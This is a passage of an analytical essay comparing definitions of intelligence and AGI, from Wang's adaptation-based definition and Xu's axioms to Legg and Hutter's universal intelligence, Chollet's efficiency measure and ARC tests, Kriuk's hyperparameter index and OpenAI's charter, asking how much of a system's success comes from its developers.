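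The updated model is still a different model, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that the old tests remain valid for it. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by 13.7 points over one cycle of six updates, in which they also re-rounded the model at intervals. A hospital that had relied on the original results would want to retest the model after it was updated.

An operator might therefore switch off learning in a system capable of it, and have developers prepare and test each update instead. From outside, this system would look much like one that couldn't learn without its developers, so the number of updates developers make is weak evidence of how many the system needed.

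## What do definitions based on adaptation require?

Pei Wang and Bowen Xu both define intelligence as an ability to adapt. If developers stop a model from learning before they release it, both would therefore deny that it shows intelligence from then on, even though it keeps the skills it already has. Wang's definition is older and stricter, and Xu built his largely from the same ideas.

### Wang's definition

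In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) defined intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system "to adapt to its environment while operating ...".

Wang arrived at this definition by comparing the human mind with ordinary computing. To solve a problem by computation, someone specifies the correct output for every valid input, finds an algorithm that produces it, and runs the algorithm on a computer. This doesn't work if nobody can specify the correct outputs, nobody knows an algorithm, or every known algorithm takes too much time or memory. For example, nobody can specify the correct career for every person, yet people choose careers and mostly manage. Wang thinks intelligence is this ability to do one's best with the knowledge and resources one has.

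In Wang's sense, a system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it can run that procedure. An intelligent system has to work without being able to count on either, and Wang says it must therefore be finite, work in real time and be open.

A system is finite if its speed and memory stay roughly constant. Like Xu, Wang wants the system to manage this capacity rather than just use it.

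Working in real time means that a new task can arrive at any moment, even while the system is busy with another. Every task also has a deadline or at least some urgency, so an answer loses value as time passes. For example, even a perfect reply to a customer who wants to change a delivery address is useless once the parcel has left.

An open system accepts tasks with any content, although it can restrict their form. The shop's email sorter may accept only text, but to count as open it can't reject a message because the topic is new or the message contradicts information it already has. It has to respond reasonably even when the task is beyond its current skills.

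Wang calls these conditions the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources. They describe the system's overall situation and don't apply to every task, since it will also meet easy problems that it knows exactly how to solve. Under these conditions, the system can never be certain that an answer is the best possible, because it hasn't had time to consider everything and the future may not resemble the past.

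Wang defines adaptation as a system using its past experience to predict the future and to divide its limited resources among its tasks. The definition covers only changes within a single system's lifetime, so it excludes the evolution of a species. Wang judges adaptation by the attempt rather than the result. For example, a driver who switches to the route that was fastest all month has adapted, even if new roadworks make it the slowest route that day.

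On this view, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which people call instinct in animals and computation in computers. Wang doesn't consider fixed abilities inferior in general. A fixed solution is usually simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, and neither kind of system does well in a chaotic one. Intelligence has the advantage when the environment changes, but not too fast or too radically.

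In NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), Wang's own program based on this definition, developers still supply the grammar, inference rules and control routines. The system's beliefs, goals and skills come mostly from experience and remain open to revision. NARS divides its time among many tasks according to their priority, so it may handle the same question differently on different days. It starts with few skills, and Wang advises against using it when a designer already has an efficient solution.

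Fixed parts can still be useful in such a system. *State of AI at the dawn of 2021* (Hammer and Lofthouse, 2021) describes a robot that had to find and pick up a bottle. A neural network trained in advance recognised the objects, while a version of NARS learned during the mission how to explore and avoid obstacles.

### Xu's construction

Xu wanted a definition that would keep Wang's main idea but still cover most existing research on machine learning. Xu builds it in six steps:

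1. **The learning axiom.** If an information system is intelligent, it can learn, which means that it can adapt to its environment.
2. **Adaptation.** Externally, the system's performance by some measure tends to improve while the environment is relatively stable. Internally, the system's state changes in certain directions.
3. **The resource axiom.** Any intelligent system has limited memory and limited processing speed, in theory as well as in practice.
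4. **Intelligence.** This is the capability to adapt to an environment with limited computational resources.
5. **General intelligence.** This is the capability to adapt to an *open* environment with limited computational resources.
6. **AGI.** An AGI is a computer that adapts to an open environment with limited computational resources and satisfies certain principles.

Xu considers an environment open if the system knows only a small part of it and can't rely on the rest being similar. Patterns the system has learned may stop holding, and there is no set list of problems. A chess program's environment is closed because the rules never change and every problem is a chess position. A shop may begin selling in Portugal, lose its main supplier or face a new tax, so its environment is open.

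Xu leaves the "certain principles" unsettled because he wants people who disagree about them to see that they can still agree on the rest of the definition. He writes *P* for the principles of intelligence and *P*<sub>G</sub> for the larger set that general intelligence requires. Cognitive scientists might include perception, planning or emotion. A neuroscientist might add a rule about how connections between neurons strengthen, and a computer scientist might add a method of searching through possible moves. Researchers who care only about results might leave the set empty.

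Without any principles, the definition of intelligence is very broad. A web browser that stores the pages someone visits will load them faster the next time. Its internal state has changed through experience, its performance has improved and its memory is limited, so it is intelligent by steps 2 and 4 unless a principle in *P* excludes it. Xu may not mind, since he is willing to call a microbe intelligent if it can learn. But the definition then depends largely on its principles to match what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence".

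### Why "limited" and not "insufficient"?

Xu wants traditional machine learning to count as intelligent, so he writes "limited" where Wang writes "insufficient". A network that learns to recognise tumours has limited memory and computing time, but these may be enough for the job. It adapts with limited resources and so meets Xu's definition of intelligence, but it doesn't meet Wang's.

Wang had already explained why he preferred the word "insufficient" to "limited". A system with limited resources can avoid trouble by accepting only tasks it knows it can handle, but one with insufficient resources must also deal with tasks that exceed them.

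The difference mostly disappears in an open environment, where limited resources will not always be enough. Xu therefore considers Wang's definition of intelligence almost equivalent to his own definition of *general* intelligence. The main remaining difference is real-time operation, which Wang requires and Xu moves to the principles because not all researchers accept it.

### Universal intelligence

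In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition that doesn't limit resources. They had reviewed about 70 definitions of intelligence and summarised them by saying that intelligence measures how well an agent can achieve goals in a wide range of environments. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that this summary combines two ideas that other definitions often treat separately. "Achieving goals" refers to skill at tasks, and "a wide range of environments" refers to generality and adaptation.

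Legg and Hutter turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

Here *π* is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. *μ* is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward is never more than 1. *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Σ adds up the results for all environments in *E*, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

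The factor 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> gives simple environments more weight. If the shortest program for an environment is 5 bits long, its weight is 1/32, and an agent with an expected reward of 0.8 there adds 0.025 to its score. An environment that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, so it has to find out from experience to do well in many of them.

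AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, has the highest possible score. It starts with every environment in *E*, weighted as in the formula. It discards environments that conflict with what it observes, calculates the expected reward of every possible plan across the rest, and takes the first action of the best plan. At the start, it maximises the sum in the formula, so no other agent can score higher.

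AIXI learns, so it satisfies Xu's learning axiom. It fails his resource axiom because it would need unlimited computation to go through every environment and plan it considers. It fails Wang's test for the same reason. AIXI never has to decide what to ignore or forget, and it faces no time pressure, because the environment does not change until AIXI acts.

Legg and Hutter saw leaving resources out of their definition as a strength. They called adding resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong", because people don't normally judge something's intelligence by the resources it uses. Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied, and that people don't usually admire someone for trying every possibility and picking the best. Wang has a point about tests, but those limits may only be a practical way to compare people whose brains are much alike. They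 don't prove that a slower mind with the same answers would be less intelligent.

Wang also objects that an agent in this framework can change its rewards but not its environment. This is too strong, because an environment in *E* can contain a bridge that the agent burns, after which the agent can no longer cross the river. But the agent can't change the underlying rule that determines what follows from each action. Wang's stronger point is that the framework assumes such a rule exists and that a computer could simulate it. He thinks this confuses physicists' descriptions of the world with the world itself.

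The definitions also differ on systems that don't learn. Legg and Hutter's formula scores every agent by the reward it earns, so an agent with a fixed strategy can score higher than one that learns. For Wang and Xu, the fixed agent isn't intelligent at all. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, is also cautious about such scores. One system may be more intelligent than another even if intelligence has no natural unit, and some pairs of systems may not be comparable.

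The table applies the three definitions to several cases, assuming that Xu's *P* and *P*<sub>G</sub> are empty.

| Case | Intelligent for Wang? | Intelligent for Xu? | Generally intelligent for Xu? | Legg and Hutter's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | No | No | Very low |
| AlphaZero while it trains on chess | No | Yes | No | Low |
| AlphaZero's finished chess network | No | No | No | Low |
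| AIXI | No | No | No | The maximum |
| A person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Presumably much higher than AlphaZero's |

### Does an adaptive system still need its developers?

Xu's final definition of AGI doesn't mention developers, so it may not pick out the same systems as a definition based on developer intervention.

Suppose the email sorter can adapt to an open environment. When Portuguese messages arrive, it misfiles most of them at first. The staff move them to the right folders, and the sorter gradually learns which Portuguese words go with which folder. An adaptive system can thus begin to learn a new problem without its developers intervening to set it up.

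An adaptive system may still not learn a problem well enough, because Xu requires only that performance tends to improve. If the sorter filed 10% of Portuguese messages correctly in January and 12% in December, it would be adapting, but the shopkeeper would have called the developers long before December. To conclude that a system needs no developer intervention, one also needs a standard for how well and how quickly it learns.

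Running without developers doesn't show that a system can learn, since exhaustive search and a bundle of ready-made solvers can both do so and never learn. Xu likewise argues that a system able to adapt to an open environment can learn a wide range of tasks, but that performing many tasks doesn't show that a system learned any of them, because programmers may have programmed it to do them.

Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University gives a practical reason to think the two conditions usually go together. *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (Thórisson, 2020) describes a general agent as one that handles new things without "calling home". An agent that walks through a city for an hour meets so many combinations of circumstances that nobody could calculate the right responses in advance and store them in a table. Thórisson concludes that the agent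 has to rely on creativity and learning.

This is a good argument against a table of stored answers, but a fixed program doesn't have to be a table. A calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, using a method that never changes. A fixed program for walking through a city would need much more general methods, but the number of new situations doesn't prove that such methods are impossible. Developers of self-driving cars have bet that something like this is possible. Hammer and Lofthouse note that people expect these cars to drive as soon as they are delivered, with the necessary components already in place. The bet is riskier when the rules themselves change than when new situations are variations on old ones.

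### Is the learning axiom argued for?

Xu calls his two starting points axioms because he finds them "too intuitive to be worth further arguments", but he does give some reasons for the learning axiom. People and animals solve many kinds of problems, and one could suppose either that each kind needs its own intelligence or that a single ability lies behind all the solutions. Xu writes that the first view is no better than the second, and takes the single ability to be learning. But this is no reason to prefer the second view. Even if a single ability lies behind every solution, it might be reasoning, which can work without learning.

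Xu also considers a critic who insists that a calculator is intelligent because it surpasses people at arithmetic. He answers that the ability to solve a particular problem is a skill, and that a system acquires skills through intelligence. But the calculator acquired its skill through its *designers'* intelligence. Saying that this doesn't count assumes that a system must learn for itself, which the critic denies.

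The axiom is thus mostly a stipulation, which is not a fault in itself. Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which reports how people use a word, from a working definition, which proposes a use that will help research. He judges working definitions by four standards that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1950: similarity to the word's common use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

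The axiom's similarity to ordinary usage is good for calculators, which few people call intelligent. It fits less well with Drexler's expert who can no longer form long-term memories, whom most people would call intelligent. Its fruitfulness is also uncertain. Wang's definition has guided work on NARS for decades, but Gemini Deep Think reached its gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad with fixed weights. Wang could reply that he is asking how a system can learn to solve problems beyond its current abilities, and that solving hard problems was never his aim.

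### Intelligent in training, but not in testing

Xu remarks that typical machine-learning systems exhibit intelligence only while they train, which follows from the learning axiom. By this definition, AlphaZero showed intelligence during its hours of training on chess, but not when the finished network defeated Stockfish. Testing a frozen model on a benchmark likewise measures only its skill, and researchers would have to watch the model learn to observe its intelligence.

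Xu separately asks who solved the problem and whether the system can still adapt. AlphaZero's network does well on the first question, because it acquired its knowledge of chess from its own games rather than from its developers. But it can't adapt any further, so it isn't an AGI by Xu's definition, which requires a computer that *is* adaptive.

Xu's own wording also makes his remark less drastic. He says what these systems *exhibit*, while he defines intelligence as a *capability*. A person in a dreamless sleep exhibits little intelligence but still has it. Whether a frozen model also keeps the capability depends on what belongs to the system. The weights alone can't change themselves, whereas the weights together with the training program could resume learning tomorrow. (Whether a model adapts when it learns from the text in front of it, with its weights unchanged, is a further question.)

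### Objections to Wang

In 2020 the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a special issue of commentaries on Wang's article. According to Hammer and Lofthouse, the journal had invited 110 leading experts to take part. Wang had already answered several of the objections in the article, some more convincingly than others.

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the definition excludes two kinds of intelligent beings. One is the "Resilient Expert", which has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never runs short of either. Bees come close when they navigate. They use landmarks, the sun's position and, on overcast days, the polarisation of light, and they track their own speed and direction. A bee rarely lacks what it needs to find its way, yet its navigation seems intelligent.

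Wang allows an intelligent system to have sufficient knowledge for some tasks, but not for its situation as a whole. Crosby and Shevlin anticipate this answer and ask readers to imagine an expert with plentiful knowledge and resources in every domain. Wang could reply that no such expert can exist in an open environment, where new information may overturn any belief. This reply is good if the environment is open. If the environment changes very little, Wang has to say that the expert acts on instinct, however impressive it is. The same disagreement arises over a frozen model whose training covered almost everything it encounters.

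Their other case is the "Fragile Genius", for example a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably find food or clothes. Crosby and Shevlin think most people are fragile geniuses, because few could feed themselves or treat an injury without the knowledge and technology of their society. They suggest that the definition should give more weight to the difficulty of the tasks a system can solve.

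The composer is a weaker counterexample than the expert. Nobody has an algorithm for writing a great symphony, and no composer has time to try every combination of notes, so composers work with insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang also regards intelligence as a matter of degree and doesn't require a system to adapt equally well to everything. Still, his definition contains no measure of how difficult the composer's work is, a gap Crosby and Shevlin want to fill.

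In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020), Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin argues that nobody can understand Wang's definition without the two and a half pages that follow it. Readers can't tell from "adapt to its environment" whether a system must have beliefs or tasks, and they need the explanation to understand "insufficient". Stone concludes that the definition fails Wang's own standard of exactness.

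Thórisson considers Wang's definition the most important one proposed so far, but supports part of this criticism. Sand "adapts" to the shape of a bucket, and species adapt through evolution, but Wang means neither. Thórisson would add that the system or someone else must be able to constrain the adaptation at will. An intelligent agent can do the dishes before noon or without breaking any, and can set itself such conditions, but no one can set them for evolution. Wang's article excludes evolution in its explanation of the definition, not in the definition itself. Wang also concedes there that even a formal definition needs interpretation when people apply it, which is a fair defence of having to explain a definition but doesn't make this one exact.

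In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, William Rapaport (2020) of the University at Buffalo objects that Wang defined intelligence but not artificial intelligence. Rapaport would define the field as the study of how much of cognition computers can carry out. He also questions Wang's contrast between intelligence and computation. AI researchers have long used heuristics, which are exact algorithms for finding a good-enough solution. Rapaport takes Wang to think that a computational AI would need one master algorithm, and replies that separate modules with a central coordinator might be enough.

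In his article, Wang says little about the word "artificial" because he thought the difficulty lay in "intelligence". He accepts that every step NARS takes is algorithmic, but claims that the system combines these steps anew for each problem, depending on its experience and the time available, so it has no fixed algorithm for a whole type of problem. Rapaport's coordinator could work this way too, but it would meet Wang's definition only if it learned.

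Rapaport also reports a remark by Daniel Schlegel about the word "capacity" in Wang's definition. Without that word, an action would stop counting as intelligent once the system understood it well enough to need no further adaptation. This would build the AI effect into the definition, and a student would become less intelligent by mastering algebra. Because the definition refers to a capacity, the student still counts as intelligent after mastering algebra, since the ability to learn remains.

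*John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (Sutton, 2020) discusses a rival definition from one of the founders of AI, who described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. A system that achieves difficult goals with fixed weights could easily satisfy this definition. Wang doesn't call such definitions wrong and accepts that several working definitions can be useful, but thinks they lead to different kinds of research, which people call "AI" mainly for historical reasons.

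Stone prefers to keep them all in one field and argues that policymakers don't need a single definition. He wants rules for particular technologies in particular sectors. Wang wants regulators to separate systems whose developers fully determined their behaviour from systems that learn most of what they know after they start to run. These proposals are compatible, and the FDA's rules for medical devices combine elements of both.

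## How can the developer's share of a system's success be measured?

Wang and Xu require a system to learn, but neither definition measures how much of its success comes from the system rather than its developers. The shop's email sorter would still count as adaptive if its developers had supplied most of its Portuguese and it had learned the rest from customers. François Chollet's 2019 paper on measuring intelligence proposes a way to lower a system's score for what its developers gave it.

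### Buying skill

Developers can make a system skilled at a task by building in knowledge of the task, as Stockfish's programmers did with chess, or by training the system on so many examples that nearly every situation it meets resembles one it has already seen. Chollet argues that with enough of either, developers can give a system any level of skill, so skill alone doesn't show intelligence. One of his examples is OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, which trained on the equivalent of many thousands of years of play and beat the world champions. But within days of its public release, amateur players found reliable ways to defeat it.

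Gurevich's critique *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes an interview in which Chollet says that intelligence is a process and skill is its output. For a chess program written by hand, that process took place in the programmers.

Chollet distinguishes two senses of generalization, or success in new situations, to find out where the process took place. A system shows *system-centric generalization* if it handles situations it hasn't itself met. This is the usual sense in machine learning, as when developers train a classifier on some pictures and test it on others. *Developer-aware generalization* is stricter because the situations must be new to both the system and its developers.

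Suppose the email sorter's training examples include no complaints about customs charges, but its developers expect such complaints and give it a list of customs terms. When the sorter files its first customs complaint correctly, it has generalized only in the system-centric sense, because its developers had prepared it for the problem.

Chollet observes that the two senses coincide if the developer counts as part of the system, because the system has then encountered everything its developer has. Expanding the system in this way therefore reduces what counts as new to it. A sorter together with Drexler's automated development service may learn Portuguese without outside help. But if the service trained another shop's sorter on Portuguese last year, Portuguese is no longer new to the combined system.

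Chollet also grades generalization by how far the new situations are from the old ones. Local generalization covers new examples of a familiar task. Broad generalization covers a wide category of tasks "without further human intervention", including situations the developers couldn't have foreseen. This definition is very close to the description of a general system that Xu reports. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

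### The formula

In Chollet's framework, an intelligent system produces a *skill program*, which performs the task. During training, the system receives situations and feedback and can revise the program, but during testing the program works alone. For AlphaZero, the training procedure corresponds to the intelligent system and the finished chess network to the skill program. A skill program is therefore much like Xu's solver instance, and Chollet measures the intelligence of the system that produced it.

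Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skill. With some indices left out, his formula is:

*I* = Avg<sub>*T*∈scope</sub> [ *ω*<sub>*T*</sub> *θ*<sub>*T*</sub> Σ<sub>*C*</sub> *p*<sub>*C*</sub> · *GD*<sub>*T*,*C*</sub> / (*P*<sub>*T*</sub> + *E*<sub>*T*,*C*</sub>) ]

Each task contributes roughly its skill level times the difficulty of generalizing, divided by priors plus experience. The terms are as follows:

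- The **scope** is the set of tasks *T* over which the evaluator measures intelligence, and Avg takes the average over them.
- *θ*<sub>*T*</sub> is the level of skill that the evaluator requires at task *T*, and *ω*<sub>*T*</sub> is the value the evaluator places on that task.
- *C* is a **curriculum**, the sequence of situations and feedback that the system receives in training. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system to the required skill, and *p*<sub>*C*</sub> is the probability of each.
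- *GD*<sub>*T*,*C*</sub> is the **generalization difficulty**, which measures how little the curriculum reveals about the situations in the test.
- *P*<sub>*T*</sub> stands for **priors**, the relevant knowledge in the system before training.
- *E*<sub>*T*,*C*</sub> stands for **experience**, the relevant new information that the system receives during training.

Chollet measures the last three by the lengths of programs. Let *H*(*s*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *s*, and let *H*(*s*|*r*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *s* when it is given *r*. *S* is the shortest skill program that reaches the required skill in the test. *R* is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. Then:

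*GD* = *H*(*S*|*R*) / *H*(*S*)

*P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|system at the start)] / *H*(*S*)

*E* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> [*H*(*S*|system at step *t*) − *H*(*S*|system at step *t*, new data)] / *H*(*S*)

Generalization difficulty is close to 0 if the best program for the training situations also passes the test, and the system then gets little credit for finding that program. It is close to 1 if that program is almost no help in the test. Priors are the fraction of the solution already in the system when training begins. Experience is the sum of how much each new piece of data reduces the part of the solution the system still lacks, so irrelevant data and facts the system already has don't count.

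### An invented example

Suppose two email sorters, A and B, must learn to file Portuguese messages. The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody could measure them. The shortest program that files 90% of the messages correctly is 1,000 bits long. Both sorters get the same lessons and reach 90%. Knowing the best program for the lessons would still leave 500 of the 1,000 bits to find, so the generalization difficulty is 0.5. Developers built a Portuguese dictionary and grammar into A, while B began with little more than a general ability to find patterns in text.

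| | Sorter A | Sorter B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits missing at the start | 200 | 800 |
| Priors, *P* | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Relevant new bits from the lessons | 200 | 300 |
| Experience, *E* | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| *P* + *E* | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Score, 0.9 × 0.5 / (*P* + *E*) | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The shopkeeper sees no difference between the two sorters, but B scores twice as high. Neither needed its developers after deployment, so a definition based on developer intervention doesn't distinguish them either. Chollet's measure also lowers a system's score for help its developers gave before deployment, which the definition doesn't count.

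B has the advantage only because it used less information in total. If the lessons had given B 800 relevant bits, its priors and experience would also have added up to 1.0, and the sorters would have tied. A bit of built-in knowledge and a bit of experience add the same amount to the denominator, so learning a fact instead of starting with it doesn't make the denominator smaller.

The formula also has a problem when systems find the shortest solution. Apart from luck, a program can't end up with information about the solution that was neither built in nor in its lessons. If B had found the exact 1,000-bit solution, its *P* and *E* would have had to add up to about 1.0 or more, and its advantage would have vanished. B can score higher only because it found a different program that works equally well. Among systems that do find the shortest solution, a low starting point can no longer raise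 the score through the denominator, and most of the difference in scores comes from generalization difficulty. A system with a lot of built-in knowledge may then even score higher, because it can succeed after lessons that reveal very little, which is the reverse of what Chollet intended.

### Can anyone calculate it?

Gurevich, a logician, objects that the formalization is "not even sound in a sense", because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Mathematicians usually ignore this because changing the language changes any length by no more than a fixed number of bits, but that number can be enormous, and Chollet divides one length by another. In Gurevich's example, one language gives a task a generalization difficulty of 1 bit divided by 100, or 0.01, which is nearly the easiest possible. Another language adds a million bits to both lengths, so the same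 task's difficulty becomes 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, which is almost 1 and nearly the hardest possible.

An evaluator could avoid this by always using one language with very little built into it. Gurevich accepts that in principle, but points out that no procedure can calculate these lengths, or even always approximate them to within a fixed error. Any program someone writes puts an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, but in general they can't know how much shorter it might be. Gurevich concludes that the mathematics is not essential to Chollet's approach but can serve as inspiration for it. He also doubts that intelligence as a whole reduces to efficient learning, though he finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one manifestation of it.

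In practice, Chollet held priors and experience equal instead of calculating them. The same 2019 paper introduced a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task has a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, which the test-taker has to apply to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so practice on one should help little with the next. The tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children acquire very early and which includes counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist. If people and machines start with roughly this knowledge and see the same few examples, a tester can compare their skill directly.

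The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has kept a small part of his original mathematics. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the test made of unfamiliar games, describes a check that each game is really new. The designers asked whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. The check is practical because it uses only programs that someone has written, but a better programmer might find an overlap that the designers missed. To measure efficiency, the foundation replaced Chollet's formula with a count of the player's actions.

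### Which tasks?

The score depends on the scope the evaluator chooses and the value they give each task. A's knowledge of Portuguese counts as a prior only for tasks where Portuguese helps. If the scope were sorting Finnish mail, A might start with no more relevant knowledge than B, and their ranking could reverse. Evaluators who disagree about which tasks matter can therefore rank the same systems differently without making a mistake.

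Chollet accepts that a system is intelligent only relative to some scope, and that people's own general intelligence is specialised for the kinds of problems people face. He therefore recommends using human tasks as the scope, whereas Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence covers every environment a computer could simulate. *ARC-AGI-3* accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition settles the scope in principle, but no test can include every human skill, and grids and small games are a narrow sample.

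Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, raised a more basic doubt in a reply to Gurevich. He accepted that Chollet has a model but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to, since people use "intelligence" for so many things. This objection is weaker if the formula is meant to measure only how much of a solution came from the developers, rather than everything people mean by the word. The developers' share is a reasonably clear idea, even if it is hard to calculate.

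### What did the model already know?

For a model trained on much of the internet, it isn't obvious what counts as a prior. All the training data counts as experience if the evaluator starts measuring before training, but everything in the weights counts as priors if the evaluator starts at deployment. This choice matters less than it seems, because priors and experience are both in the denominator. The larger problem is that nobody knows how much the weights already contain about a given task.

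In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC tasks, which store each colour as a number. The prompt contained only the numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. They concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model, but could not tell whether this was deliberate or how much it raised the model's score.

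A secret set of test tasks doesn't fully solve this problem. A company can have a model invent tasks similar to the public ones, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that repeating this can produce millions of tasks, enough to cover the whole area so densely that the model has little left to work out during the test. The foundation believes something like this has happened with its first two tests, by accident or design. The company never needs to see the secret tasks, and the model may never have met an identical one, but the model's skill still comes from its training data, as Chollet described in 2019.

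The foundation responded by making the secret games in its third test unlike the public ones. It also excludes from its official ranking any systems that developers prepared specially for the test, arguing that they fall short of developer-aware generalization. Both steps reduce the developers' advantage but do not measure it. The second also requires knowing how a company prepared its model, which outsiders may not be able to check.

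Priors are easier to examine in small systems that learn from almost no data. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is a network with only 76,000 weights. It starts from random values for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on one graphics card. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version, it scored 4%, while the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on a secret set of tasks with a far larger model and a great deal of artificial training data. CompressARC clearly relied less on data, but its developers still built knowledge of this kind of puzzle into its design. For example, rotating a grid or exchanging its colours doesn't affect how the network searches for a rule. Nobody knows how many bits of information that design supplies, so we can't use Chollet's formula to determine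 which of the two systems is more intelligent.

### Counting the settings people choose

Other researchers have tried to account for human help without measuring information. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) suggests that an AI result demonstrates more progress the less human fine-tuning it needed, other things being equal. That condition is essential because people and machines sometimes achieve more together when people contribute more. In *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) list resources that usually go unreported alongside a system's performance, including data, expert knowledge, human oversight, computing and development time. They don't require these to be combined into one score. They count a new system as an advance if it offers a combination of performance and resource use that no earlier system could match, such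 as equal performance with less expert help.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, proposes a simpler measure, the number of hyperparameters that people must set. A hyperparameter is a setting that people choose before a system starts work, such as how strongly each mistake changes a network's weights during training. Kriuk describes a stage between narrow and general AI, called artificial adaptive intelligence, which a system reaches to the extent that it needs "no human-specified tunable hyperparameters" while performing competitively on diverse tasks. He doesn't think any existing system fully meets this standard.

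Kriuk turns the definition into an index:

*α* = (1 − *h* / *h*<sub>max</sub>) · *ρ*

Here *h* is the average number of settings people must choose when using the system on a task, *h*<sub>max</sub> is the number for a hand-tuned specialist system, and *ρ* is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. In an invented example, the specialist needs 50 settings, while a new system needs 5 and performs 95% as well. The new system's index is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855.

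Kriuk argues that large general-purpose models still require this work. Someone has to choose a prompt template, the settings for fine-tuning, or which documents the model should retrieve, and he regards these choices as hyperparameters under other names. He considers most such models narrow, however many tasks they can do, because people make the adjustments when circumstances change.

This usefully corrects the claim that a model adapts whenever someone can adapt it. But it counts dependence on people, many of whom are users, and users' ordinary instructions aren't developer intervention. To measure dependence on developers, an evaluator would have to exclude those instructions.

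A count also leaves out how much information each choice contains. The choice of training data may count as one setting, and so may the rate at which the network learns. If developers add a million labelled Portuguese emails, they may have changed only one setting while supplying nearly all the information the sorter needs. Chollet's measure would reflect this difference, if anyone could calculate it. Kriuk concedes that settings differ in importance and suggests weighting them, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

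Kriuk's rules also conflict. In one version of his definition, settings are acceptable if they stay the same for every task. Elsewhere he says to count every default value because a person chose it, so a system with 50 settings, 48 of them defaults, still has 50 human choices. The first rule is closer to a definition based on developer intervention, since a default that nobody has to change for a new task requires no intervention. Counting defaults is closer to Chollet's definition, since it includes preparation as well.

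Removing settings from a system can hide the developers' share of its success without reducing it. For example, developers might replace ten settings with an automatic search that needs twelve of its own. Kriuk would therefore add the system's own settings to *λ* times the settings of the procedure that built it, where *λ* is a number the evaluator chooses. If *λ* is 0, the developers' earlier choices are not counted, and if it is 1, they count as much as choices made during use. But other people designed the building procedure, using procedures of their own, and Kriuk stops the count at whatever the research community already shares. Chollet's priors raise the same difficulty, since developers also got their knowledge from earlier sources.

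To measure developer intervention alone, evaluators could set *λ* to 0 and record what developers had to change after deployment for each new kind of task. They would need information that companies rarely publish. Kriuk describes engineers who notice that a deployed model is getting worse, adjust how it processes its data, retrain it and redeploy it. None of this appears in the model's documentation, and to outsiders the system seems to have been running by itself.

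## Which definitions judge a system by what it can do?

Most definitions of AGI from AI companies and their researchers judge a system by the range of tasks it can do and how well it does them, regardless of how it gained those abilities. Under these capability definitions, learning can still matter, usually as one task among many. Outsiders can give a system tasks and look at the results, but they rarely know how much work developers do on it after deployment.

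### Economically valuable work

In its charter, first published in 2018, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The charter doesn't mention learning after deployment. "Highly autonomous" presumably means the systems need little supervision while they work. A system could therefore meet the definition even if its developers retrained it every month.

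Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI, had earlier proposed an "employment test", which AI programs pass if they have at least the potential to completely automate economically important jobs. *What is AGI?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), leans towards this test and suggests a list of jobs with a vocational exam for each. No person could pass every exam on a long list. MIRI expected that an AGI could train itself in all the skills, but high marks wouldn't show whether the system had done this or its developers had prepared it for each exam.

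Some jobs require learning. An accountant has to remember what a client decided last month and apply a tax rule that didn't exist last year. A system that forgot everything overnight would do this badly unless someone gave it notes each morning. OpenAI's definition may therefore indirectly require some learning.

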